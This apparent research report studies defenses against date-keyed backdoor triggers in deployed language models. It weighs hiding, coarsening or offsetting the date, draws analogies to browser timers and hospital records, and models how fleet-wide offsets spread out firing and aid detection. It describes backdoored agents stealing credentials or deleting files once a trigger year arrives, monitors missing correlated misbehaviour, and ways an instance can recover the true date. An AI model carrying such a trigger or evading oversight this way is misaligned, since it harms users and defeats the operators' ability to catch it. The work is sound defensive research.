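Gemini 3 also doubted real events when it was given the date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a user reports that the model took the date in its system prompt, 18 November 2025, to be in the future and so treated the user's real newsletter as fiction. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model had search and a date in February 2026, but its reasoning still described real news as satire, a simulation or a test. It reached a reasonable answer nearly every time, but only after a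 lot of extra reasoning.

These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. But they suggest that withholding the date causes only part of it, because these models sometimes treated the current date as doubtful even when the prompt stated it.

### How much precision different tasks need

How much users lose when the date is hidden depends mostly on the task. The table sorts common tasks by how precise a date they need and gives the likely effect of each version of the defense. Some entries are based on the experiments described below, and the others are inferences from what the task requires.

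| Precision needed | Typical tasks | Withholding | Coarsening | Randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Translation, most coding | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Small differences between instances |
| Year | Current law, latest product version | Outdated answers | The year usually suffices, the decade doesn't | Answers that were right in another year |
| Month | News | Old news presented as current | The month usually suffices, the year doesn't | Searches for the wrong period |
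| Day | Deadlines, bookings, ages | No answer, or advice about events already over | Fails if the date is any vaguer than the day | Wrong bookings and ages, given with confidence |
| Minute | Monitoring | No way to tell whether a reading is fresh | Fails even with the exact day | False alarms if the clock and the data disagree |

Coarsening the date hides the year only if the model gets nothing more precise than the decade, which is too vague for every task in the table that needs a date.

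### Translation and coding

An operator probably loses little by removing the date from a translation or coding assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from chat templates where possible, to make test results easier to reproduce.

Randomizing the date has a small drawback even for these tasks. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, a model's scores on its best and worst dates in 2024 differed by an average of 4.8 percentage points across nine models, and by as much as 7.3. For translation, the largest gap was 2.84 points of BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Translation researchers often report improvements of less than one point. These gaps compare the extremes of a whole year, so two instances with randomly chosen dates would usually differ by less.

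Longer answers were more sensitive to the date. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had a small Llama model reason step by step, different dates changed its first few words, and the rest of its reasoning then diverged. Showing the models five worked examples didn't remove the effect.

A coding agent needs at least the year to choose a software version, renew a certificate or fix a bug in a calendar.

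### Laws and other facts that change

Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025, changing thousands of addresses. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) used this reform to test whether models give current answers. They asked 67 models which province an old address belongs to, and found that at least 20 had information about the reform.

Models that knew about the change often didn't apply it. When the question contained no date, 14 of those 20 models answered with the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses whose province had merged into another. Adding "as of" and a recent month and year to the question raised six models to 100%, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%.

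The most direct evidence that removing a date line can make answers outdated comes from Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Its chat template states the training cutoff and the current date. With these lines, the model gave only the new province in 55% of its answers. Without them, it gave only the new province in 9% and only the old one in 89%. When the template gave a date from before the reform, 99% of answers were old, so the date itself seems to matter, not just the cutoff.

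Most other models made little use of a date in the system prompt, at least when they weren't reasoning. With the current date there, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers, so withholding it would do little harm on this task. Putting the date in the question worked better, especially with reasoning on, when seven of eight models never gave only the old province. An operator can't easily withhold a date that users put in their questions.

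A false date did the most harm to models that were mostly reliable without one. When the system prompt said it was 1 January 2025, every model gave only the old province in 80% to 100% of its answers. Most of the models had done almost as badly with no date, but Claude Opus 5.5 had given only the old province 6% of the time.

Users would have trouble noticing these mistakes. An answer with only the old province looks just like a correct one, and someone asking for an address's location probably doesn't already know it. A note in the answer that the date is unknown would at least give the user a reason to check.

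An operator may recover some of the lost accuracy without revealing the year. Adding the Vietnamese word for "currently" to the question worked about as well as a date for three Claude models, which then put the new province first in 92% to 100% of their answers. The added word can only help with changes a model learned about in training. For a law passed after the training cutoff, the model needs a document, which will often contain a date.

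Giving the model only the year would usually be enough for facts like these, but not in the year of the change, since both the old and the new provinces existed during 2025. Giving it only "the 2020s" would extend that ambiguity to the whole decade.

### News and search

Search can supply current facts, but a model still has to work out which results are current. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents on 320 questions about things that change daily or monthly, such as the weather and stock prices. The best models were right only about 46% of the time, even though the agents received the current time in their system prompt, as Phan and Nguyen note.

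Failures to find or read the right page accounted for 45% of all errors. The other main problem Zhou and colleagues highlight is temporal confusion, in which an agent reads about an event in 2024 and then continues as if 2024 were the present. An agent without a stated date would have even less information with which to correct this mistake. Zhou and colleagues report no results for agents without a date, so the size of this effect is unknown.

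Good documents can partly replace a date. Phan and Nguyen tested seven small models that didn't know about the reform. Given a passage describing the new provinces, the models answered 71% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they also received an older passage, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated. Labeling each passage with its date reduced that share by at most 4 percentage points.

An operator could therefore remove such labels without losing much accuracy on this task. Removing them wouldn't reliably hide the year, because the passages often mention it. Supplying only current documents would do more for accuracy, but someone with access to the real date would have to select them.

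### Bookings, deadlines and ages

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle an appointment that has already passed. For example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, then returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agent still has notes telling the user to fast and rest before the appointment, but no record of whether the user went. It should not tell the user to prepare for the check-up.

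When the prompt contained no date but the agents had a clock tool, they often gave this outdated advice. Of the 92 responses given after the appointment date by agents that had checked the clock, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming. When the agent hadn't checked, 31 of 32 treated it as upcoming, though 25 of these came from one model that never checked the clock in these conversations. The responses without a clock check are the closest the study comes to showing how an agent with no access to the date would behave.

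Putting the date in the prompt reduced outdated advice from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. Much of the remaining outdated advice came from the model failing to use the date. In 116 of 346 responses, the model's reasoning included the fact that the appointment had passed, but its answer still contained advice to prepare for it.

A false date would probably make these mistakes more consistent, because the models followed the date they were given. All 70 responses treated the appointment as upcoming when the user asked for advice as of a date 15 days before it, and none of the 69 did when the date was 30 days after it. The study used invented conversations in Chinese, so error rates may differ for real users.

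The four agents that showed their reasoning also checked the clock in 157 of 168 responses when the prompt gave no date. Withholding the date line from a scheduling agent would therefore achieve little unless the operator also removed or falsified the clock. But in Phan and Nguyen's tests without reasoning, five of six models never used the date tool offered to them. A request about "tonight" more obviously requires a date than a question about an address does.

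For some of these tasks, an operator could leave out only the year. "Today is 14 July" is enough to count the days until 26 July, and it wouldn't activate a trigger that looks for "2026". But it isn't enough to calculate an age or find the day of the week. In 2026, 14 July is a Tuesday, but a model that assumes it is 2025 would think it was a Monday and might book the wrong date for Friday. Supplying the weekday would fix the booking but help reveal the year, since 2020 and 2026 are the only years from 2020 to 2036 in which 14 July is a Tuesday.

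### Monitoring

An agent that watches a server or a patient needs to know when its last reading is too old to trust. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind (2025)* compares how models and people decide whether to use a tool again after some time has passed. Even with timestamps, no model's normalized agreement with people exceeded 65%. Prompting helped most models only slightly, but training them to do this looked more promising.

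Monitoring needs the most precise time, but it may be among the easiest tasks to protect because the agent usually needs to know how long ago something happened, not the year. Software can label a reading "4 minutes old" or give the time of day as 14:32 without revealing anything about the year.

### Letting software do the date arithmetic

The same approach could work for other tasks. Ordinary software would read the real date, do the calculation and give the model only the result. The best evidence that this improves accuracy is another test by Su and colleagues, in which software indicated to the agent whether the appointment date had passed. Outdated advice fell from 73 of 123 matched cases to none.

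That test did not hide the date, however, because the software's note also gave the current date and the date of the appointment. An operator could shorten the note to "the appointment has passed", but nobody has tested whether this works as well. As a side effect of the note, the agent used words associated with completion in 102 of 189 responses, and it often seemed to assume that the user had attended, which the records did not show.

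As with an email marked "two days ago", the result can reveal the current date if the model also sees the date of the event. If the agent's notes put the appointment on 6 May 2026, the word "passed" alone is enough to activate a trigger for 2026 or later. The operator would also have to hide the appointment's date, for example by changing the notes to "check-up, 30 days ago".

The software must also restrict what the agent can ask. An agent that can ask whether a date of its choice has passed could enter 1 January 2026 and learn from one answer whether 2026 has begun. A safer tool would accept only the names of stored events.

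| Task | What the software could do | How the year could still reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Book "next Friday at 3 p.m." | Convert the phrase to a date and send it to the booking system | A confirmation that contains the full date |
| Check a deadline | Report "12 days left" | The deadline's own date in a document |
| State a person's age | Insert the number after the model has written its reply | The finished reply, if it returns to the model in the next turn |
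| Check a sensor | Report "4 minutes old" | Timestamps in the original data |
| Find the current law | Select the version now in force | Dates in the legal text |
| Summarize this week's news | Search only the past seven days | Almost any article |

The model can handle bookings without knowing the date by passing on the user's words, but ordinary software often includes the date in its replies. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a program checks whether a Beijing theater has any performances the next day. It reads the date from the computer's clock, searches the theater's website and returns an answer beginning "Tomorrow (2025-11-1)". The operator could delete the date from that reply without affecting the search.

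Ages are harder to provide without revealing the year, because the model may already know when someone was born. *MEMERAG* (2025), a set of test questions for search-based systems, uses "How old is Yann LeCun?" as an example of a question that depends on the date. LeCun was born in July 1960, so if software tells a model on 14 July 2026 that he is 66, the model can infer the year. The operator could avoid this by having the model write a placeholder that software replaces with his age before the user sees the reply. The conversation history sent back to the model would have to keep the placeholder.

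Leaving dates to software works only when the model doesn't need the result for its own reasoning. A placeholder can supply the date at the top of a letter, but it can't help a model decide whether a medicine is suitable for the patient's age. Software is also little help with news or legal research, where the dates are part of the material the model has to understand.

An operator could instead give the date only to requests that need it. *MEMERAG* used a language model to find and remove questions that require the current date or recent information. A similar filter could send translation requests to instances without a date and scheduling requests to instances with one. Fewer instances would then be exposed to a year-keyed trigger, but it could still activate in all the scheduling instances at once. Those instances are also likely to have access to calendars and email, so protecting only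 the translation instances might leave the more dangerous ones exposed.

### What developers already do to save money

Some developers already leave exact times out of prompts because including them makes stored computations harder to reuse. Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents* warns against starting a system prompt with a timestamp precise to the second. It lists Claude Sonnet's price as $3 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or $0.30 when the provider can reuse stored computations. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for five minutes, according to the monitoring company Datadog.

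To calculate how much precision this incentive removes, suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a day that all start with the same 10,000 tokens, and the requests are frequent enough that the stored copy of those tokens never expires.

| Time stated at the start of the prompt | New copies stored per day | Daily cost of those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| To the second | 1,000 | $37.50 |
| To the day | 1 | about $3.03 |
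| To the year | None on most days | about $3.00 |

Giving the time to the day instead of the second saves more than $34 a day, and most tasks that don't involve monitoring would lose little. Giving only the year saves only about 3 cents more. Developers who coarsen the date to save money will therefore tend to stop at the day, which still leaves the year available to any trigger.

Developers can also get the saving from caching without making the time less precise. Basedash's *How a timestamp was busting our prompt cache* describes a system prompt that ended with the current date and time, so the provider stored a new copy on every turn and never reused one. Basedash moved the date to a later message that changes every turn anyway, so the stored part of the prompt stayed the same and the model still received the date.

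## Blurred clocks in web browsers and shifted dates in hospital records

Nobody has tested vaguer or randomized dates on a backdoored model, but web browsers and hospitals have long obscured times and dates for other reasons. Browsers give pages an imprecise clock so that malicious pages can't use it to steal data, and hospitals shift the dates in patients' records before sharing them with researchers. The analogy to year-keyed triggers fails in several places.

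### Why browsers blurred their clocks

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A program can't look inside the cache, but with a precise clock it can time a read and tell whether the data was there.

Spectre, a flaw made public in January 2018, turned this into a way to read secrets. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) explains that when the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves the data it fetched in the cache. An attacker can provoke a wrong guess that makes the processor read a secret and then load a memory location that depends on it. The attacker then times reads of the possible locations to find out which one the processor loaded, which reveals the secret. Mozilla (2018) warned that a malicious web page could read data from other websites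 this way.

The attacker has to detect differences of around 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Firefox's main timer once reported time to the nanosecond, but after earlier cache attacks the major browsers reduced the precision to about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second). The privacy-focused Tor Browser reduced it to 100 milliseconds. In response to Spectre, Mozilla reduced Firefox's precision again, to 20 microseconds, and disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets scripts share memory. Edge also made its timer less precise, and both Edge and Chrome disabled SharedArrayBuffer, according to *Meltdown and Spectre attacks* (Catanzaro, 2018). Browsers also added jitter, small random errors in the reported time.

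### How researchers rebuilt the clocks

Browser makers already had reason to doubt that this would be enough. *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* (Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues, 2017) had shown that a web page could recover a precise clock from an imprecise one or build its own.

One method, interpolation, uses the regular ticks of the blurred timer. A script first counts how many times it can add one to a number between two ticks. To time an operation, it starts the operation on a tick and, when the operation finishes, counts until the next tick. If the ticks are $R$ apart, $n$ additions fit between them, the script counts to $c$, and $k$ ticks pass after the start, then the operation took about

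$$t \approx kR - c\,\frac{R}{n}$$

Suppose the ticks are 5 microseconds apart and ten additions fit between them. If an operation starts on a tick and the script counts four additions between the end of the operation and the next tick, the operation took about 3 microseconds. The timer alone could show only 0 or 5.

A script can also measure time without a timer by reading a number in shared memory that a second script keeps increasing by one. This is why browsers disabled SharedArrayBuffer, the feature that provides the shared memory. Scripts that send each other messages as fast as possible can also serve as a clock, though a less precise one.

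The table gives the resolution of each clock that Schwarz and colleagues measured in three browsers. Fuzzyfox is an experimental version of Firefox that randomizes when the timer ticks and is meant to blur other features that could serve as clocks.

| Clock | Firefox | Tor Browser | Fuzzyfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official timer | 5 microseconds | 100 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| Interpolation | 500 nanoseconds | 15 microseconds | Did not work |
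| Messages over a broadcast channel | 145 microseconds | 55 microseconds | 760 microseconds |
| Counter in shared memory | 2 nanoseconds (test version) | Not available | 2 nanoseconds |

Random ticks stopped interpolation, but they had no effect on the counter in shared memory. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that blurring every possible clock, including undiscovered ones, would be very difficult, and recommended fixing the underlying leak in the system or the hardware instead. Withholding the date from a prompt has the same weakness, since a coding agent can still get the year from a commit or a certificate.

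Aleph Security (2018) built a Spectre attack that worked despite both the clock's lower precision and its jitter, but found that these changes made the attack much slower and harmed some legitimate web applications.

### What browsers relied on instead

Browsers later added site isolation, which puts pages from different websites in separate processes so that a malicious page can reach less secret data. They then restored high-resolution timers, according to Pass the SALT's *In Search of Lost Time*. This resembles Matsuoka's advice to limit what an agent can do instead of relying on the trigger never reaching it.

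Hiding the time may work better where one company controls the whole environment. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on shared servers, lets the clock advance only after a program makes a request, and it disables the parallel scripts that could count time. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) reports Cloudflare's claim that programs therefore can't build accurate timers. The closest equivalent for a language model is an agent confined to a folder, with a false clock and no internet access. A program that can contact other machines may be able to use their clocks, and *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* studies this kind of attack.

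### One offset for each patient

Hospitals need to hide dates because an admission date can help identify a patient. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) notes that US privacy rules let hospitals publish the year. But a record that gives only years doesn't show whether a patient's fever started before or after an operation.

MIMIC, a widely used database of patient records from a Boston hospital, moves the dates instead. It picks a random number of days for each patient, called the offset, and adds it to all of that patient's dates. If $d_{p,i}$ is the true date of event $i$ for patient $p$, and $\Delta_p$ is the patient's offset, the published date is

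$$\tilde d_{p,i} = d_{p,i} + \Delta_p$$

The offset cancels out when a researcher subtracts one date from another, so a 23-day gap between hospital visits is still 23 days in the shifted records.

The date offsets in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* move every hospital stay to between 2100 and 2200 but preserve the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season. Patients over 89, whose age could help identify them, appear to be more than 300 years old.

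The next version also publishes an approximate true date. As Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, each patient has a reference year on the false calendar, such as 2150, and a three-year range containing the true year, such as 2011–2013. They added the range so that researchers could account for changes in medical practice. *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders* used it to exclude patients from before 2014, whose records did not consistently use the newer diagnosis codes.

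An operator could copy this arrangement by giving a model an exact false date and a vague true one. However, a range such as "2026–2028" could activate a trigger for 2026.

### What researchers lose

When each patient's dates are shifted by a different offset, it is impossible to tell which patients were in the hospital on the same day. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* notes that researchers may no longer be able to calculate measures such as bed occupancy and nurses' workload. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* gives another example, the effect of long queues on a busy day.

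*Lifting Hospital Electronic Health Record Data Treasures* describes a hospital project that matched records from different sources before shifting their dates, because some of the matching depended on exact times. Model instances given different dates would have the same problem when they work together. If one agent schedules a delivery for 17 July 2031 on its own calendar and another plans staffing on a calendar set to 2023, software with the real date has to translate between them.

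A constant offset preserves more information than coarsening does. For research on how outbreaks spread, *How does date-rounding affect phylodynamic inference for public health?* suggests adding the same secret number to all the dates on which laboratories sampled a virus. Samples from 2000, 2001 and 2002 might be dated 3000, 3001 and 3002, which keeps the intervals needed to estimate growth rates.

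### Recovering the real dates

The University of California, San Francisco moves all the dates in a patient's notes back by the same number of days, so a single known date can reveal all the others. *Nonspecific deidentification of date-like text in deidentified clinical notes enables reidentification* (Alexander and Beatty, 2022) reports that the university's software also changed text that only looked like a date, which made it possible to recover every date for certain patients, including their birthdays. Doctors often record normal muscle strength as 5/5, for instance. If, in an invented example, the software reads this as 5 May and changes it to 4/21, a reader can work out that the patient's dates have moved back 14 days.

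Patterns in the records can also narrow down the offset. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) found that staff at one Belgian hospital wrote 91.4% of notes from Monday to Friday. If few of a patient's shifted notes fall on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, those days were probably the weekend. Holidays can narrow the possibilities further, though the weekly pattern alone doesn't reveal the year. Hellemans and colleagues recommend offsets of more than a year in either direction.

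The contents of a record can reveal the year more directly. A diagnosis of COVID-19 means the patient was treated in 2020 or later, regardless of the dates in the record. US hospitals switched to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes in October 2015, so a patient whose codes change from the old edition to the new one between two stays probably had one stay before the switch and the other after it.

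Some hospitals try to remove such clues. *RMS*, which describes a system for monitoring patients' breathing in intensive care, reports converting old units of measurement to the latest ones so that nobody could use them to infer when a patient was admitted. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* describes software that also replaces years standing alone, as in "CABG 1996" (CABG is a heart bypass operation).

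It is less clear how often shifted dates expose patients. Hellemans and colleagues cite an audit of notes from 2.75 million patients, which estimated that fewer than 0.025% of the patients (about 690 people) were at risk of identification through shifted dates. But identifying a person is harder than finding out the year of a hospital stay, so this low figure is little evidence of how well shifting hides the year.

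### Shifting dates in a language model's prompt

The closest test of date shifting on language models also comes from privacy research. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes software that replaces personal details with realistic substitutes before a prompt leaves the user's computer, then restores the originals in the model's reply.

Changing each date separately can reverse the order of events. In one prompt, an article written in August 2014 and updated in January 2017 became one written in 1981 and updated in 1909. Elmahallawy and colleagues compared this method with constant offsets on 97 documents, each with two dates, using a small Llama model. The table shows how often each method preserved the order of events and kept them on the correct side of the present, and how often the dates the model calculated were correct after the software restored them.

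| Treatment of the dates | Order | Past or future | Calculated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 73.2% | 100% |
| Each date changed separately | 53.6% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Same offset for all dates in a document | 100% | 5.2% | 97.9% |
| Same offset, also applied to the stated current date | 100% | 77.3% | 97.9% |

Shifting the document's dates without shifting the stated current date made the model confuse past and future events. An operator who changes only the date line creates the reverse mismatch, because the documents keep their real dates. Shifting the document's dates and the current date by the same amount removed the problem in this test, although the model was right only about three-quarters of the time even with the original dates.

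Elmahallawy and colleagues also tried limiting the offset so that no date crossed the real present. This kept 75.3% of events on the correct side, but dates moved by only 34 days, and 11 of the 97 documents didn't change at all. Such small shifts would rarely hide the year.

The software doesn't yet cover tool calls or long-term memory, which an agent would need. For example, an agent told that it is 2037 might book a meeting in that year, so the software would have to subtract the offset from the meeting date before the request reached the calendar.

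### Choosing and keeping an offset

Each instance therefore needs a constant offset that applies to every date it sees. If its notes carry over between conversations, the offset must carry over too, or a note from yesterday might appear to come from five years in the future. For the same reason, instances that share a project's files should share an offset. Hellemans and colleagues advise storing offsets separately from the shifted records and restricting access to them. An operator would need a similar list of offsets to interpret its logs.

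An offset that changed with every reading would also hide less. If each reading were wrong by a random number of days between $-S$ and $S$, the average of $m$ readings would typically miss the true date by about $S/\sqrt{3m}$ days. With errors of up to 4,000 days, a model that stored 100 readings could typically estimate the date to within about 231 days. The same is true of 100 instances that compare their dates, even if each instance's offset is constant, as long as the offsets center on zero. MIMIC-III avoids this by shifting every patient's dates into the future.

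Privacy software and a defense against year-keyed triggers need different offsets. Elmahallawy and colleagues reject any offset that preserves the day of the week or comes within 15 days of a whole number of years, because those patterns could reveal that the dates have moved. An operator who only wants to hide the year could choose such an offset. Adding 4,018 days, or 574 weeks, turns Tuesday 14 July 2026 into Tuesday 14 July 2037. The agent could then book "next Friday" correctly, as long as software converted the year. The dates of holidays that move from year to year, such as Easter, would still be wrong.

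The false calendar also keeps moving forward, so an instance whose dates are set back may reach the trigger year later instead of never.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Browsers could blur their clocks with little harm to most web pages because attackers need more precise timing than those pages do. Firefox's 20-microsecond clock resolution is about 2,000 times as long as the timing differences a Spectre attacker has to detect, but it is precise enough for most pages. With dates, the attacker needs less precision than a user booking an appointment, because a trigger can work from the year alone and the booking requires the day.

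A browser attacker also has to measure time repeatedly to extract a secret, so slowing the attack limits how much leaks. But a model needs to receive the year only once, and that information stays correct until January.

In other ways, a backdoor is easier to defend against. The attacker behind a malicious web page can write new code when browsers change their timers, but a backdoor in a model's weights can't adapt to a defense introduced after training. A backdoor also may not search for the date. The credential-stealing agent, for example, probably responds only to the date in its system message.

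Hospitals have an easier task than an operator because they can finish removing clues before anyone sees the data. An agent receives new emails, files and web pages while it works, and software has to shift all their dates as they arrive. Researchers who use MIMIC also know that a hospital stay dated 2150 didn't happen in that year, whereas Zahran and colleagues' Llama models sometimes refused harmless requests when given a date that far away.

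## Giving each instance a different date: a worked calculation

A constant offset keeps an instance's calendar consistent and determines the day that instance reaches the trigger date. The calculation below estimates how far different offsets would spread out the failures in a large fleet over time. The numbers are invented, because nobody appears to have tried this on a real fleet or measured how often operators catch a misbehaving agent.

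### One million instances

Suppose an operator runs a million instances of a model with a threshold trigger for 2029, which fires once the stated date reaches 1 January 2029. The instances are all in service from 2026 to 2031, and for now the trigger depends only on the stated date. The operator gives each instance an offset between −730 and +730 days, using all 1,461 possible values equally often. If $T$ is the trigger date and $d$ is an instance's offset in days, the instance starts firing on the true date

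$$t = T - d$$

An instance whose calendar runs 100 days ahead starts firing 100 days early. About 685 instances (1,000,000 divided by 1,461) start firing each day from 2 January 2027 to 1 January 2031, and half the fleet has started by the date the attacker chose.

| What the prompts state | First instances fire | Most that start on one day |
|---|---|---|
| The true date | 1 January 2029 | 1,000,000 |
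| The true month or year | 1 January 2029 | 1,000,000 |
| The true decade | 1 January 2030 | 1,000,000 |
| Dates up to two years ahead or behind | 2 January 2027 | About 685 |
| Dates up to two years behind, none ahead | 1 January 2029 | About 1,368 |

Coarsening doesn't spread the failures out over time, because every instance gets the same vaguer date. Giving only the decade delays the simultaneous failure by a year, which helps if the operator replaces the model or finds the backdoor in that time. But if the model treats "the 2020s" as including 2029, the backdoor could fire in all million instances as soon as the operator makes the change.

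Offsets also limit how many instances fire at once under an equality trigger, which fires only while the stated year is 2029. With true dates, all million instances would fire throughout 2029. With offsets spread over four years, at most 365 of the 1,461 calendars show 2029 on any given day, so no more than 25% of the fleet fires. The number of instances firing rises to about 250,000 during 2027, stays there until the end of 2030, and falls to zero during 2031, but each instance still fires for a full year unless somebody stops it.

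### How soon someone would notice

Early failures are useful only as a warning. Suppose each firing instance has a chance $q$ of being caught on each day that it misbehaves. By the end of day $n$, the first day's instances have misbehaved for $n$ days, the second day's for $n-1$, and so on. If the chances are independent, the probability that someone has caught at least one is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1-q)^{685\,n(n+1)/2}$$

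If $q$ is 0.1%, the probability is about 50% after one day, 87% after two and 98% after three. By then the trigger has fired in 2,055 instances, or 0.2% of the fleet, and the attacker's date is still almost two years away.

If every instance were given the true date, the operator would find out just as quickly, since about 1,000 instances would be caught on 1 January 2029 alone. But the trigger would already have fired in every instance, leaving none to protect.

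The next table shows what happens when the misbehavior is harder to catch.

| Chance of catching a firing instance each day | Days until detection is at least 90% likely | Instances that have fired by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 2,055 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 5,480 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26 | 17,810 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82 | 56,170 |

If the misbehavior is ten times harder to catch, the number of failures before the warning only about triples, because instances whose trigger has fired accumulate and each one adds a chance of detection every day.

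The assumption of independence makes the defense look too effective. All the instances hide their misbehavior in the same way, so a monitor that misses one theft will probably miss the others too. In that case $q$ could be close to zero for the whole fleet, and the offsets would give the attacker two extra years of undetected theft.

Organizations do miss intrusions by AI agents. Matsuoka recounts that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into real organizations' systems. Two of the organizations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions.

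### Early failures from wrong clocks in 1992

Wrong clocks have set off date triggers early. The Michelangelo virus overwrote the hard disk of an infected PC on 6 March. In 1992, some computers failed to count 29 February, so their clocks ran a day ahead and the virus activated on 5 March. Tech Monitor reported one case at a branch of Southern Illinois University, with damage estimated at $600.

Before these early strikes, CERT/CC (1992), a center that coordinates responses to computer security problems, had already advised all sites to test for the virus before 6 March. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th*, the virus reached only a few thousand machines, although reports had put as many as 5 million at risk.

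Some users could have avoided Michelangelo's trigger by changing the date. Magid (1992), in *Michelangelo Virus Is Alive and Virulent, Waiting for March 6*, mentioned setting the computer's clock to 7 March but considered antivirus software a much better solution. Such software could recognize and remove Michelangelo because analysts had already studied it, but an operator with a backdoored model may not know the backdoor exists.

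### Stopping the other instances

After the first detection, the operator still has to stop the instances that have not fired. In the example, about 685 more fail each day, so a month's delay results in more than 20,000 further failures.

The operator also has to work out that the date is responsible. A single agent caught stealing credentials could look like a victim of prompt injection, an attack in which malicious instructions arrive in an email or web page. With a log of the offsets, the operator could check whether the first few instances caught had all just reached 2029 on their calendars and, if so, search the records of other instances with the same stated date. It could then freeze every calendar at an earlier date while it investigates, which is faster than replacing the model.

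A warning to one operator may not protect others. Matsuoka compares withdrawing a backdoored model to patching widely used software, except that modified, compressed and offline copies may stay in service. If other companies run 300,000 of the million instances with true dates and ignore the warning, those 300,000 still fire together on 1 January 2029. Matsuoka also warns that others can reuse a trigger once it is known. Other attackers could then try to set off the remaining copies by putting a 2029 date where the model will read it.

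### Does spreading out failures reduce the harm?

If nobody ever detects the backdoor, symmetric offsets change when the harm occurs but not the total. Some instances start misbehaving up to two years early and others up to two years late, but the average starting date is still 1 January 2029. By 1 January 2031, the fleet has accumulated about 730 million days of misbehavior with or without the offsets.

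Published models of diversification explain when spreading failures does better than this. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* observes that approaches borrowed from insurance and portfolio management leave the expected loss unchanged, so they appeal only to risk-averse people. In its own model, however, running different software on different machines lowers the expected loss. A queuing model in *Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk management* (2011) includes a likely reason: machines that fail together take longer to repair.

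The same effect could be large for a fleet of agents. Suppose each instance that fails deletes one customer's files, and the operator notices each failure at once and can restore 1,000 customers' files a day. If a million instances fail together, the last customer waits 1,000 days and the average wait is about 500. If 685 fail each day, the operator can restore every customer's files the same day. The benefit depends on backups that the agents can't reach, and Matsuoka notes that agents may use the same credentials to damage the backups.

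Shared failures also raise the reserves a company needs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates how much capital a company would need per agent to cover recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. The figure is $2,245 for a single agent and $153 each for 256 independent agents, but $782 each for 256 agents that share one base model. Different dates would make failures from a date trigger more independent but would not fix the other faults the agents share.

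An operator could instead use several different models. Evidence from ordinary errors suggests that their failures would be less independent than the number of models implies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many failed in the same ways.

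A planted backdoor might be less widely shared than these errors, unless it came from poisoned text on the public web. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how to train several accurate models on a single dataset so that they rarely all fail together. If the dataset were poisoned, all of those models might still learn the trigger.

### The cost of running some calendars ahead

With symmetric offsets, the defense triggers some failures early. A customer whose agent deletes files in January 2027 loses them two years before the attacker intended. If the operator had planned to retire the model in 2028, then without the defense that customer would never have been harmed.

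Starting late makes this much worse. Suppose the operator introduces the offsets on 1 July 2028, 184 days before the trigger date. The 547 of 1,461 offsets that set the date at least 184 days ahead already give a date in 2029, so about 374,000 instances fire on the day the defense begins. An operator that doesn't know the trigger year can't rule this out, so it should introduce future dates gradually.

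Setting dates back but never ahead avoids both problems for a threshold trigger. With offsets spread evenly from zero to 730 days behind, no instance fires before 1 January 2029, and about 1,368 more start firing each day from then on. At a detection rate of 0.1%, the chance of a warning is about 75% after the first day and 98% after the second. The operator gets no advance notice, but more than 99% of the fleet is still behaving normally when the warning comes.

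A calendar set two years behind may show a date before the model's training cutoff, which can cause refusals. The operator could avoid this by waiting until two years after the cutoff to introduce the offsets. Setting calendars back could also reactivate an equality trigger for a year that has already passed. The average error is one year in both designs, so users lose about the same amount of accuracy.

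### When instances learn the real date

So far, every instance has relied on its stated date. Suppose instead that 60% learn the real date from clocks, commits or emails, and that the trigger follows the real date in those instances. They ignore their offsets, and 600,000 fire together on 1 January 2029. More generally, if a share $\lambda$ of a fleet of $N$ instances learns the real date, the number that fire together is

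$$N_{\text{together}} \approx \lambda N$$

This leak weakens the early warning much less than it weakens the spreading. The other 400,000 instances still follow their offsets, and about 274 of them start firing each day from January 2027. At a detection rate of 0.1%, the chance of catching at least one is 24% on the first day, 56% by the second and 94% by the fourth. An operator that catches one in those first days has almost two years to protect the 600,000 instances that have the real date.

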